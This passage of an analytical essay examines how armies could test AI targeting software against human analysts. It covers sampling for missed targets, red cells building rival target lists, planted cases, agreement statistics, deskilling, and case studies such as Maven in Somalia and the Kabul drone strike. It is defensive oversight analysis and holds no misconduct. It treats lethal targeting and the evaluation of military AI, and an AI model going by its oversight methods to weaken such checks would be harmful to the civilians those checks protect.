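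Suppose the 300 valid targets are scattered among 100,000 buildings. The machine's 250 nominations include 200 of them, leaving 100 among the other 99,750 buildings. A sample of 2,399 of those buildings would contain two or three valid targets on average. About one sample in eleven would contain none, so the machine would appear to have missed nothing. About one in ten would contain five or more, so the machine would appear to have missed over half of the valid targets, when it had missed a third. Reviewers would need to go through about 20,000 files to find as many missed targets as the analysts found by searching.

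*The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) similarly warns that samples of this size may reveal a major failure but cannot guarantee success. In Cronin and Vickers' cancer example, finding one cancer instead of two among the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans would raise the scan's estimated sensitivity from 77 to 87 per cent. They also simulated studies of 5,000 people in which doctors verified only a tenth of the results, mostly positive ones. Even after the standard correction, such a study was about as precise as a fully verified study of 100 people.

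An army can make its sample more efficient by including more of the buildings that scored just below the threshold and giving each of them less weight in the calculation. This works if most of the missed targets scored close to the threshold. If the machine gives a well-hidden workshop the same score as an ordinary house, the workshop will still be very hard to find by sampling.

The legal test has another weakness, which armies could easily copy. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, by an executive at a discovery firm who has advised plaintiffs, describes a hypothetical search in which software passes documents to people, who wrongly discard many relevant ones. If testers sample only the documents that no person read, they estimate that the search found 76 per cent of the relevant documents, but if they sample all the documents, including those people accepted and rejected,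 the estimate falls to 37 per cent.

The author has an interest in stricter tests, but a real comparison found a similar gap. According to Cameron, in *Gen AI TAR*, the law firm Redgrave reported in June 2026 that a 24-person team working with older software had apparently found 100 per cent of the relevant documents, judging by a sample of the discards. A blind expert's review of a random sample from the whole collection put the figure at 64 per cent. (The expert later changed ten answers after seeing an AI's reasoning, so the standard was imperfect too.)

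The military equivalent is a valid nomination that an analyst wrongly rejects. A sample of buildings the machine did not nominate will never include it, so the army also has to sample the nominations that analysts rejected. The checkers should not know which group a building came from, because they may expect to find nothing if they know they are reviewing rejects.

### Would this only lengthen the strike list?

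Asking people to find still more targets could worsen the mass targeting that critics worry about. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), the former American official Steven Feldstein argues that armies use these systems mainly to generate as many potential targets as possible, and that leaders have confused the number of strikes with success. The article also relays a report that Admiral Cooper told Washington in July that the list of targets in Iran had been "mostly exhausted". A commander in that position might welcome 20 more targets.

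But the comparison can also reveal which kinds of object the machine selects too often. The ICRC's *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (2025), a post on the Red Cross's law and policy blog, describes software that looks for temporary command centres. If its training data do not reflect local religious or cultural practices, it may mistake peaceful gatherings for enemy activity. The invented nominations could break down like this:

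| Kind of object | Machine nominated | Of which valid | People nominated | Of which valid |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Weapons stores and workshops | 130 | 115 | 40 | 35 |
| Launch sites | 60 | 55 | 22 | 19 |
| Suspected command posts | 60 | 30 | 8 | 6 |
| Total | 250 | 200 | 70 | 60 |

Suspected command posts make up 24 per cent of the machine's list and 11 per cent of the human one. People may be bad at finding command posts, so the difference alone does not show which list is right. The check shows that half of the suspected command posts on the machine's list are false, compared with about a tenth of its other nominations. The army could then require more evidence before it accepts a suspected command post, which would shorten the strike list.

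This only partly answers the objection, because a large enough blind review could find the same fault without adding any targets. The human list is most helpful when the file is misleading. A reviewer with pictures of men arriving at a house every Friday may conclude, as the machine did, that it is a command post, but an analyst who starts by asking how the group's commanders communicate may have no reason to nominate the house.

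An army also doesn't have to attack what is on a comparison list. NATO's definition of a target allows for non-lethal means, so calling a building a target does not commit anyone to bombing it. The army could keep the list in an office with no authority to nominate targets for attack, but a commander who is short of targets might overrule this. It would be safer to have analysts search last year's intelligence about territory that soldiers have since occupied. Nobody would need to attack the buildings, and soldiers could go inside to check which nominations were correct. But the results would describe last year's enemy and perhaps last year's software.

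Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the American government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the risk depends mainly on whether anyone checks a decision afterwards, not on whether a person or a machine makes it. He added that armed forces rarely ask for AI tools designed to prevent civilian harm. Analysts could help prevent it directly by searching for protected places instead of targets. If they found 30 schools and clinics in a district and the no-strike list contained 24 of them, staff would know that the list was missing a fifth of those places and which six to add first.

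## Red cells that build their own target lists

Analysts who search a few districts without a prompt may find targets that a machine missed. But a commander acts on a finished list, which also depends on how the staff vetted and ranked the nominations. A red cell could test that list by finding, vetting and ranking targets without the machine. Soldiers already use the terms "red cell" and "red team" for several other kinds of work.

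### Critics, enemies and rivals

Many red teams criticise plans by looking for untested assumptions. Others play the enemy. Sandoz's *Red Teaming* describes an American experiment in 1999 and 2000 on attacking mobile targets, in which a red team played an opponent who adapted to the attacks. A red team can also take the evidence available to the main staff and work out its own answer to the same question.

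The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) uses "red team" for the critics and "red cell" for the people who play the enemy, and notes that readers often confuse the two. The slide presentation *Red teaming* lists devil's advocacy, red cell exercises and "Team A/Team B" as separate techniques. A red cell that builds its own target list belongs under Team A/Team B, so a British officer might want another name for it.

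A red cell gives an army a benchmark only if it builds its own target list. Suppose critics read a list of 40 nominations and object to five. Because they have seen the list, their silence about the other 35 is as hard to interpret as any other approval, and they have little reason to mention a target that isn't on it. People playing the enemy might discover that a tarpaulin hides a launcher from the software, which is useful, but they don't pick targets, so they produce nothing to compare with the staff's list.

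### Team A and Team B

The best-known rival analysis took place in 1976. A panel of outside advisers to the American president believed that the government's National Intelligence Estimates had been understating the growth of Soviet nuclear forces. George Bush, then director of central intelligence, agreed to let outsiders, known as "Team B", study the same data as the government's analysts. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978), Team B consisted of three teams, two working on technical questions and one on Soviet objectives.

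Some of the procedure was sound. The government analysts and the outsiders wrote their drafts separately, with only occasional contact, and then met three times to argue. The committee thought the technical teams had made a constructive contribution.

The committee was much more critical of the team on Soviet objectives. The organisers had drawn its members from one end of the range of opinion, which the committee thought settled the outcome in advance. The team also spent much of its effort attacking old estimates when it was supposed to write alternatives to parts of the 1976 one. The agencies sent fairly junior specialists to debate well-known outsiders, and somebody leaked the dispute to the press. Mitchell (2006), in *Team B Intelligence Coups*, quotes a CIA official who compared the debates to a high-school football team playing the Washington Redskins.

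Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan defended the choice of members. He wrote that the exercise was meant to find out why earlier estimates had been misleading, so it made sense to pick people who disagreed with those estimates. This is a good way to choose critics, but it would make a red cell's target list useless as a benchmark. If an army staffed the cell with analysts who thought the machine nominated too few targets, their longer list would mostly reflect how the army had chosen them.

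The committee declined to judge which team had been right about the Soviet Union. Senator Malcolm Wallop objected that nobody can assess an estimate's quality without asking whether it was accurate, and he was surely correct about estimates used as a benchmark. Team B expected the Soviet Union to have built perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but Mitchell puts the real number at 235. One bad forecast doesn't settle the larger argument about Soviet intentions. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) maintains, in its introduction to extracts from Team B's report, that American analysts still make some of the mistakes Team B criticised, such as looking at each of an adversary's weapons programmes in isolation.

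Team B's reasoning about submarines is a clearer warning for anyone compiling a target list. The team found no evidence that the Soviet Union could detect submarines without using sound, but suggested that it might have deployed a system to do so anyway. A red cell that reasoned this way could nominate a civilian building where no rockets had been found, treating their absence as evidence that the enemy had hidden them well.

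### American red teams from 2004 to 2026

After the invasion of Iraq went wrong, the US Army founded a school in 2004 to train planners to challenge assumptions. Within a decade, many of the combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations, had red teams. Gerber (2026), in *Who Stress-Tests U.S. War Plans?*, recalls serving on Central Command's team in 2012 and 2013. The team questioned the command's assumptions that Afghan forces could hold off the Taliban after the international mission ended and that Bashar al-Assad would soon fall in Syria. The planners accepted that the team might be right, but they had no procedure for turning its doubts into alternative plans, and nobody had to show those doubts to decision-makers.

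The Afghan government collapsed in 2021 and Assad stayed in power until December 2024, so the team's doubts look justified in hindsight. But a former member chose these two cases, and there is no count of how often the team was wrong.

A May 2016 Joint Chiefs of Staff doctrine note, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Red Teams Needed to Critique Military Operations*, recommended keeping command red teams "organizationally, physically, and intellectually separate" from the intelligence staff. It also recommended that different people approve each group's work if both studied the same problem. These arrangements are close to what a red cell needs, but the note was not binding.

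In 2012, *Don't box in the red team*, an article in Armed Forces Journal, warned that independent red teams might disappear if doctrine treated them mainly as a way to imitate others. Something like that seems to have happened. Gerber writes that many commands kept cells that played the enemy and disbanded the standing teams that examined the command's own reasoning. The Army withdrew the school's funding in October 2021. Partly because separate teams took too much time and money, the British defence ministry's 2021 handbook shifted the emphasis from formal red teams to a "red team mindset" for everyone, which may improve an officer's judgment but doesn't produce a second target list.

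On 29 August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The strike team had mistaken a man's car for a threat to the airport. According to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021), Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, blamed "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns". Confirmation bias is the tendency to read new evidence as support for an existing belief. Said's review recommended placing people with a strike team to question its conclusions, Army Times' *Watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike* (2021) reports. Such people would probably have had time to speak up in Kabul, since The Intercept (2021) reports that the errors occurred during eight hours of surveillance. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program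 After the Kabul Strike* criticised the recommendations as modest and noted that they covered only strikes in self-defence.

Said was asking for critics, who would have sat with the strike team, known that the car was under suspicion, and watched the video with that in mind. A rival analyst would have watched it in another room, with instructions only to describe what the driver was doing. The analyst might have described an ordinary working day, which would have given the commander a reason to wait.

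The Department of Defense's more ambitious *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan* (2022) called for combatant commands to develop red-teaming procedures to combat bias throughout the targeting process, and for the Army to set up a new school. Although the department called red teaming "an independent function", it did not ask the teams for rival target lists. It wanted them to support planning and sometimes act as devil's advocates.

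The new school held its first course between August and October 2023, and the Stimson Center's *Tracking Implementation of the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan (CHMR-AP)* reports that commands took on red-team staff. In May 2026 the DoD Inspector General (2026) found that the department had not fully achieved any of the plan's 11 objectives by the deadline at the end of September 2025. In February 2025 the Army had proposed scrapping the plan. As of April 2026, the defence secretary had not announced a decision, but the Army had already stopped paying for red-team instructors and the plan's steering committee had not met since December 2024.

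Parts of the plan formally remained in place. The Joint Staff had revised its targeting doctrine, and a department-wide instruction on civilian harm was still in force, though officials expected to finish reviewing it by the end of 2026. The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which the plan had created and federal law still requires, kept some full-time staff. It had about 30 before the Army merged it into other offices, according to *Army Eliminates Office for Minimizing Civilian Deaths on Battlefields* (2025).

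The US Army removed designated red-team posts from its divisions in September 2025, according to The Forge's *Farewell US Army's Red Team, Long Live Red Teaming*. But in *Maximize Your Returns*, published in the Army War College's journal in August 2026, Oren argues for placing trained red-team members in divisions, brigades and battalions. Oren counted only 235 such positions across the Army and its reserves in September 2024. Oren wants these members to take part in every stage of planning. This might improve plans, but people who have helped write a target list cannot also supply an independent one. A commander who followed Oren's advice would still need to keep a few of them out of the planning.

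### Building and scoring a rival list

The 2016 note suggests that a red cell's analysts should work away from the main staff and send their list to an office outside the targeting chain, perhaps at a higher headquarters. They still need to know what the commander is trying to achieve. Armed Forces Journal's *A better way to use red teams* describes a "trusted agent" who explains a plan to red cell players without giving away details that would skew the test. For targeting, the agent could pass on the commander's objectives, the rules of engagement and the no-strike list, but none of the machine's nominations.

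The staff and the red cell should stop accepting new intelligence at the same time, such as midnight on Sunday. Otherwise one team could do better only because an informant called on Monday. Each team should choose its own sources before the deadline, because a red cell that had to work from the staff's folders would share any outdated records in them, like the one on the school at Minab.

Fixing the length of the lists would also help, so that neither team can look thorough by naming everything. In a hypothetical example, each team submits its best 40 targets, a custodian seals both lists, and checkers later determine which entries were valid.

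| | Entries | Valid targets |
|---|---:|---:|
| On both lists | 25 | 23 |
| Only on the staff's list, made with the machine | 15 | 9 |
| Only on the red cell's list | 15 | 11 |

The staff got 32 of 40 entries right and the red cell got 34. The 25 shared entries count equally for both teams, so the difference comes from the 30 that only one team chose, and with so few cases it could easily be luck. The army would need to repeat the exercise many times before concluding which method was better. The checkers also have to examine the shared entries, since two of them were false.

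A single round can still be useful if the custodian traces what happened to the 11 valid targets that only the red cell listed. The machine may never have nominated them, an analyst may have rejected them, or the staff may have ranked them just below fortieth place. If the machine had nominated eight of the 11 and the staff had dropped them, better software would not have helped much.

The red cell may also win because its analysts are better. To allow for this, the army could have the teams swap roles, so that the people who worked without the machine in May use it in June. Over enough rounds, differences in skill would roughly cancel out. Swapping would also prevent the mismatch of 1976, when junior analysts faced famous opponents. But everyone would then use the machine regularly, so the army should keep a few analysts out of the rotation in case the others start to choose targets the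 way it does.

Neither team should do the scoring. Mitchell judges the Team B episode against rules for debate that require an outside party to decide and the contestants to agree beforehand to accept the result. An army's scorers could decide in advance what evidence is enough to call a building a command post, then judge each entry without knowing which team listed it. They should mark a case "unresolved" if nobody can establish the truth. If 12 of the 30 disputed entries were unresolved, the commander would need to know that before hearing which team won.

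### Planted cases and false bombs

An army can reduce the number of unresolved cases by planting some whose answers it already knows. One file might describe a clinic in a former barracks and include the building's old military record. Another might contain photographs of an inflatable decoy rocket launcher that the army set up on its own training ground. For valid targets, the custodian could use old files on buildings that soldiers later searched. The machine, the staff and the red cell would all judge the same cases.

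The results are easy to score but imprecise. If the staff approve three of 30 planted clinics as targets, their true error rate on such cases could be anywhere from about 2 to 27 per cent. Even if they reject all 30, the rate could be as high as 10 per cent.

Planting false files in a live targeting system is also dangerous. The custodian would have to keep each file from reaching anyone who could order an attack, disclose it as soon as the analysts had committed to a decision, and then delete every copy, because someone could later mistake a forgotten file for a real one. It would be safer to run the test in a copy of the system with no link to any weapon, although analysts would then know that it was a test.

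Airports have long used a similar method, called threat image projection. Real bombs are so rare in luggage that a screener may never see one, so software occasionally adds the image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. The screener decides whether the bag is suspicious, and the software then reveals that the threat was false. Supervisors learn how often each screener detects the images, and screeners practice finding things they would otherwise rarely see.

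Laboratory research suggests this practice matters. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2005 that volunteers searching cluttered pictures missed 7 per cent of the objects they were looking for when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one picture in 100 did. Wolfe's group later found that newly trained airport screeners also missed a larger share of threats when threats were rare.

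Targeting analysts who almost never find a clinic among the machine's nominations might similarly stop looking for one, and planted clinics could keep them alert. But if the custodian plants them often, the staff will score better than they would in a normal week. People also tend to raise more false alarms when they expect to find something, so analysts might start rejecting valid targets that look a little like clinics. The army would have to measure both effects. It would also need to keep replacing the planted files, as airports must with their images, because people learn to recognise the ones they have seen.

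### Capture, artificial tests and thin evidence

A commander might appoint a red cell sure to give the desired answer. Mitchell describes a small Pentagon group, modelled on Team B, that officials set up after the attacks of September 2001 because they found the intelligence agencies' assessments of Iraq too cautious. A commander short of targets could likewise choose aggressive analysts, and one facing criticism over civilian deaths could choose timid ones. Drawing members by lot from everyone qualified would make this harder and would fit the Senate committee's advice that such panels be broadly representative.

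A lottery would not stop the army from closing the red cell or ignoring it. Closure is the more serious danger, judging by the American record, and a law may not prevent it, since the Civilian Protection Center lost many of its staff while the law still required it to operate. To keep a red team from being ignored, Gerber proposes requiring planners to present its findings to the commander and write down why they set any aside. American intelligence agencies have had a similar rule for alternative analyses since 2015. Applied to a red cell, Gerber's proposal would require the staff to explain in writing why each of the cell's 15 separate entries was missing from their own list.

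Planted cases may be easier or harder than real ones, and people who know about a test may take more care. An army could check for the first problem by comparing scores on planted files with scores on real cases that soldiers later resolved. It could address the second by announcing that tests happen all year without saying when, and by recording how long analysts spend on each file. If analysts spend 20 minutes on a file in an announced exercise but four minutes on an ordinary day, the exercise shows their ability but is a poor guide to their usual work. Extra care would be welcome if the possibility of a test made it permanent.

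A harder objection to answer is that nobody has shown that red teams improve decisions. Researchers at the University at Albany reviewed the practices that experts recommend for red teams. They found wide agreement on independence, support from leaders and a diverse membership, but the evidence for these practices came from anecdotes, not empirical tests. More recent advocates have not provided such tests. Oren credits red-team analysis with helping the American invasion of Panama succeed, based on an interview with a retired general, but nobody can say how the invasion would have gone without that analysis.

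Even if a red cell never changed a commander's mind, its list would help to show how well the staff and the machine were doing, provided that the list was independent and the scorers could find out the truth about enough entries. An army could also use the red cell to gather the missing evidence on whether seeing its list improves the commander's decisions. In a random half of the rounds, the commander would see the list before approving the final one. In the other half, it would stay sealed until after approval, except for any warning about a protected site. If the approved targets were no more accurate in the rounds when the commander had seen the list, the army could keep the red cell for measurement and stop expecting it to improve decisions.

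## Whether human decisions are good enough to serve as a standard

All three methods test a machine against people, and people misidentify targets too. The strike team in Kabul watched the wrong car for eight hours before it fired. So when a blind reviewer rejects a building that the machine nominated, the reviewer may be wrong, and the machine's engineers could fairly object if the army recorded the disagreement as a machine error.

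Reviewers' mistakes can make a machine look less accurate than it is. Suppose the machine and the reviewer each judge 90 per cent of buildings correctly, and their errors are unrelated. Out of 100 buildings, they will both be right about 81 and both wrong about one, so they will disagree on 18. The reviewer will be wrong in nine of those disagreements. An army that counted all 18 as machine errors would put the machine's error rate at 18 per cent, when it is 10.

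If the machine is right with probability *p*ₘ and the reviewer with probability *p*ₕ, the share of cases on which they agree is

$$G = p_m p_h + (1-p_m)(1-p_h)$$

Very different pairs of judges can have almost the same agreement rate, as these invented results for 1,000 buildings show.

| Machine's accuracy | Reviewer's accuracy | They agree | Only the machine is wrong | Only the reviewer is wrong |
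|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | 90% | 820 | 90 | 90 |
| 96% | 85% | 822 | 34 | 144 |
| 85% | 96% | 822 | 144 | 34 |

About four in five disagreements with the 96 per cent machine are the reviewer's mistakes, whereas about four in five with the 85 per cent machine are the machine's. An army that knew only the agreement rate could not tell which machine it had. Even a perfect machine would appear wrong one time in ten if the army scored it against a reviewer who is right 90 per cent of the time. Errors that the machine and the reviewer share have the opposite effect, because they hide the machine's mistakes. The disagreement rate can therefore overstate or understate the machine's error rate.

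### Comparisons of people and machines

The weight a disagreement deserves therefore depends on whether the human or the machine is more accurate, and the published evidence on that is patchy. In 2024 the press reported that Maven correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time in tests, while human analysts working with the XVIII Airborne Corps were right 84 per cent of the time. Maven did worse outside deserts, which dominated its training data. If these had been yes-or-no judgments with unrelated errors, the analyst would have been right in 78 per cent of disagreements. But the analysts misidentified about one object in six, and the software may have improved in the more than two years since.

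The US Air Force has run newer comparisons in a series of exercises called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). They test planning, which comes after somebody has identified the target. In the second exercise, in the summer of 2025, software recommended weapons to use against known targets. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the software took less than ten seconds, produced 30 times as many options as teams without it, and was about as accurate as people. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that some of the software's plans would not have worked.

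In the third exercise, that September, 97 per cent of the best software's plans were viable, compared with 48 per cent of the plans that people made, according to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account. People typically took about 19 minutes to produce a plan, and the software took less than a minute.

The 97 per cent figure is for the best of several tools, and its developers had reformatted the briefing data so the software could read it. The people had to absorb about 20 pages of unfamiliar material and solve problems outside their usual training, under deliberate time pressure. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) mentions a participant with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The officer in charge said none of the tools was ready for operational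 use. The result is poor evidence about experienced planners doing familiar work, but in war, inexperienced people also have to solve unfamiliar problems under pressure.

The order of the tests can also affect the results. MilitarySpot describes an Air Force DASH exercise in which battle managers worked through a scenario without the new software and then a similar one with it. The first run provides a human baseline, but some of the improvement in the second could come from practice. Giving half the crews the software first would separate the effect of the software from that of practice.

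The Air Force continued the series in 2026. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* reports that the tools can significantly improve command and control. Edwards (2026), in *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, quotes the exercise's research lead as saying that a well-designed team of people and machines leaves operators with more attention to spare. That may well help analysts judge targets better, but measuring workload does not establish that it does. No army seems to have published a recent comparison of how well people and software decide whether a particular building or person is a valid target, which is the task that matters most for a reserve.

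### Why war has no biopsy

A biopsy can usually settle a disagreement between a radiologist and an AI about a mammogram, although the Stockholm women did not have one when the radiologists dismissed the AI's flag. An attack, by contrast, often destroys the evidence. Drone video may show that a warehouse roof has collapsed, and a large second explosion suggests that there were munitions inside, but neither shows who was in the building.

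The official account of a strike can stay wrong for a long time. On 1 April 2018 an American strike hit a vehicle near El Buur, in central Somalia. The Intercept (2019) reports that US Africa Command announced the next day that it had killed five "terrorists" and no civilians. A year later the command admitted that the dead included a woman and a child. A Pentagon investigation accepted those two deaths but found that the strike had followed standard procedures, according to the Pulitzer Center (2023). Sahan Journal adds that the strike came after months of "target development". Anyone scoring the strike from the command's records in the summer of 2018 would have counted no civilian deaths.

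Such records can also be circular. If staff classify the dead as fighters because the target folder listed them as fighters, they are using the nomination to confirm itself. A pathologist, by contrast, can examine tissue under a microscope without relying on the radiologist's opinion.

Outside monitors provide another standard, but it can differ greatly from the official one. Airwars, a British group that tracks civilian harm from airstrikes, estimates that the American-led coalition killed at least 8,300 civilians in its campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. The coalition has accepted responsibility for 1,417. Official acceptance can also take many months, which is too long for staff who need to correct faulty software. The United States acknowledged killing more than 140 civilians in two strikes in Yemen in 2025, but the report became public only in August 2026, according to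 Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026).

Even complete facts might not settle whether a target was valid. Suppose soldiers reach the warehouse and its owner admits that an armed group stored rockets there for a week in March. Whether the building was still a valid target in April depends on whether the group intended to use it again and what an attacker would have gained by destroying it, and two competent lawyers could disagree about both. They could also disagree about whether a person was a valid target, because civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities, and the limits of that rule are disputed.

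The law also tolerates reasonable decisions made without certainty, as Kwik (2025) notes in *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*. A nomination can therefore be reasonable on the evidence available and still be factually wrong, so an army should score reasonableness and accuracy separately. If a reviewer approves a clinic as a target because every record in the file describes a barracks, the army needs to fix its records, and retraining the reviewer would not help.

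### Civilian deaths in Somalia

Given these difficulties, one might instead judge the software by its results, regardless of what anyone thought of the target folders. Shabibi (2026) tried this for Airwars in *Maven's dawn*, which compares American strikes in Somalia in the two years before and after December 2017, when the military introduced Maven's software for recognising objects in video there.

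Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) reports that the number of strikes rose from 64 to 153 and the minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79. Civilian deaths per strike rose from about 0.39 to 0.52. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the larger number of strikes accounts for roughly two-thirds of the increase in deaths. Maven may still be responsible for the additional strikes, because one of its purposes was to find more targets. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, from about one in seven to more than one in five, but with only 64 strikes in the earlier period, chance could explain a change of that size.

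Any of several other changes at about the same time could have raised the death toll without Maven. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened the rules that had required commanders to have near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors.

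Outsiders cannot separate the strikes that used Maven from those that did not, because the number that used it remains classified. The military may not be able to either. In March 2026 a spokesperson told Airwars (2026) and The Independent that it had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific strikes. Shabibi seems right to conclude that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm, but the figures also cannot show that it increased harm.

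A 2019 raid in Syria illustrates a further problem. While American troops attacked the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in a strike on it. The strike killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who later said they were farm labourers on their way home. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. In a test of object recognition, Maven's detection would count as a success and the human observers' miss as an error. But if Barakat's account is true, the vehicle was not a valid target, and the men would have been safer if Maven had missed it too.

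The command could have learned more by recording which strikes began with a Maven detection and by comparing what Maven found with what analysts found when they searched the same video unaided. It would still have needed to find out who was in the vehicles.

### Other ways to test the machine

Outcome checks measure the harm that people care about most, but they are slow and don't cover targets that nobody attacked. An army could instead test its software on a set of cases with known answers. This is quick, and engineers can repeat the test after every update. But the cases may be too easy or out of date, which can also happen when an army uses such cases to test its reviewers.

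Kwik gives two hypothetical examples of faults that a careful test could miss. In one, autonomous drones mistake civilians for targets because of patterns in the region's traditional clothing. Testers had checked ordinary local dress, but the error appears only from a particular angle. In the other, officers under pressure phrase their questions to a chatbot urgently, and its answers become faster and less accurate. Testers might never discover this, because people in a simulation may not write the way frightened or exhausted officers do.

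CSET's 2025 report on military decision-making recommends periodic certification, in which the tests are repeated while the system is in service. This should catch some changes that a single test before deployment would miss, and it gives somebody the authority to withdraw a system that fails. But a fault can go unnoticed between tests. The badly set threshold at the London screening sites became obvious within about two weeks, whereas a programme relying on annual certification might have used it for months. Certification also depends on the quality of the answers used to score the tests.

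Kwik proposes iterative assessment, in which the army keeps learning from the system's failures after deployment. Staff report incidents, investigators look for the cause, and the army uses the findings to reassess the system and warn everyone else who operates it. If one unit's drones misread local clothing, its report could prevent the same mistake elsewhere. Kwik presents this as good practice that supplements existing legal duties, and says the main difficulty is doing it consistently.

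The weakness of iterative assessment is that somebody has to notice the failure. In Kwik's chatbot example, the officers learn of their errors from a charity's report after a month of use. A blind review could give an earlier warning if reviewers who never used the chatbot began to disagree with it about cases that officers had submitted in a hurry. Iterative assessment would still be needed to trace those disagreements to the phrasing of the questions.

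Armies could also check one machine against another instead of using human reviewers. A second program can assess every case in seconds, without fatigue. But if both programs use the same data, they may make the same mistakes. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes Palantir software that looks for schools, hospitals and homes near a proposed target. It always checks the military's no-strike list, which can be out of date, so Palantir wants to add sources such as phone locations and recent photographs from aid groups. A program with those sources might find a new clinic that the targeting software had missed.

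The agreement formula also applies to two machines, so it is not possible to tell from their disagreements which one is right. Still, two machines that use different sources may sometimes make less similar errors than a machine and a reviewer who use the same file. An army with only a few human reviewers might sensibly use a second machine to choose some of the cases they review, provided they also reviewed a random sample to catch errors that both machines shared.

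### Reviewers who lose their skill

Human reviewers may also become less accurate once they start using the machine. Some of the best evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to point out suspicious growths.

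In the three months before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4 per cent of the examinations they did without AI. Nobody assigned the doctors to use AI or avoid it, so something else may have caused the decline. The total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may have been less careful.

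If the doctors did lose skill, they lost it quickly, even though they still did nearly half of their examinations without the AI. Switching off the software one day a week may therefore not be enough to keep an army's analysts skilled. Unaided work may slow the loss, but analysts probably also need to learn whether they were right. Old cases with known answers could give them that feedback. Blind reviews would also provide some practice, although nobody has tested how much practice targeting analysts need.

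A decline in the reviewers' skill would also make the reserve misleading. Suppose the machine and the reviewers are each right 90 per cent of the time, and then the reviewers' accuracy falls to 80 per cent. Agreement drops from 82 to 74 per cent, as it would if the machine had got worse by the same amount. A commander might then order repairs that the machine didn't need.

Regular tests on old cases with known answers would show whether the reviewers had changed. Keeping a frozen copy of the software would also help. If reviewers agree less often with the latest version but as often as before with the frozen one, the update probably caused the drop. If they agree less often with both, the reviewers may have got worse or the cases may have become harder.

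Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, describe similar problems in experiments that compare people with and without AI. They interviewed 16 specialists, who reported that AI systems can change during a study, that participants in the comparison group can easily get hold of AI, and that people's ordinary performance without AI changes over time. One solution they discuss is saving fixed versions of the software. An army can't save a fixed version of an analyst, so it should record how accurate its people are before the software arrives.

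### Uses that do not require perfect reviewers

Reviewers who make mistakes can still detect drift, a gradual change in how well the machine performs, although their answers should not count as the truth. If the reviewers' own accuracy, *p*ₕ, stays the same, each percentage point of accuracy the machine loses reduces agreement by 2*p*ₕ − 1 points. For reviewers who are right 90 per cent of the time, that is 0.8 of a point, so a fall in the machine's accuracy from 90 to 80 per cent would lower agreement from 82 to 74 per cent. With reviewers who are right 60 per cent of the time, the same fall would be barely noticeable, because agreement would drop only from 58 to 56 per cent.

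Investigators can also use disagreements to find the cases most worth checking. If the machine and the reviewers are both 90 per cent accurate, investigating 100 random buildings would find about ten machine errors, while investigating 100 disagreements would find about 50. Even reviewers who are much less accurate than the machine can be useful. If they are 85 per cent accurate and the machine is 96 per cent accurate, 100 disagreements would contain about 19 machine errors, compared with four in 100 random buildings.

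Even if people perform badly, their unaided judgments also provide a baseline for deciding whether the machine is an improvement. If analysts correctly judge 70 per cent of difficult cases with known answers when working alone, and 80 per cent with the software, the software is helping, although neither figure is satisfactory.

The army should send each disagreement between the reviewers and the software to arbitration. It should not treat the reviewers' answers as correct when training the software, or pay the supplier according to how often the software agrees with them, because the supplier could otherwise earn more by building software that copied the reviewers' mistakes.

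## The size of the reserve, its cost and the pressure for speed

All of these uses take analysts' time, but only pre-strike review delays attacks. People who object that war is too fast for human checks are usually thinking of that delay. An audit sample requires analysts but does not hold up attacks.

A hypothetical army shows how much the two costs can differ. Its software recommends 1,000 targets a day, of which 100 are invalid. It assigns low confidence to 200 of its recommendations, including 60 of the invalid ones. Each blind review takes two hours, and reviewers object to 80% of the invalid recommendations they see.

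| Arrangement | Targets reviewed a day | Analyst-hours a day | Attacks that have to wait | False recommendations stopped |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Audit sample of 5% | 50 | 100 | 0 | Few or none |
| Pre-strike review of low-confidence targets | 200 | 400 | 200 | 48 |
| Pre-strike review of every target | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 80 |

On eight-hour shifts, the audit takes about 13 analysts and reviewing every target takes 250. Reviewing only the low-confidence targets stops nearly half of the errors with a fifth of the work. These estimates do not include the time to review the files on rejected buildings that staff mix in to keep a review blind. Adding one such file for every recommended target would double the work.

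### How many cases an audit needs

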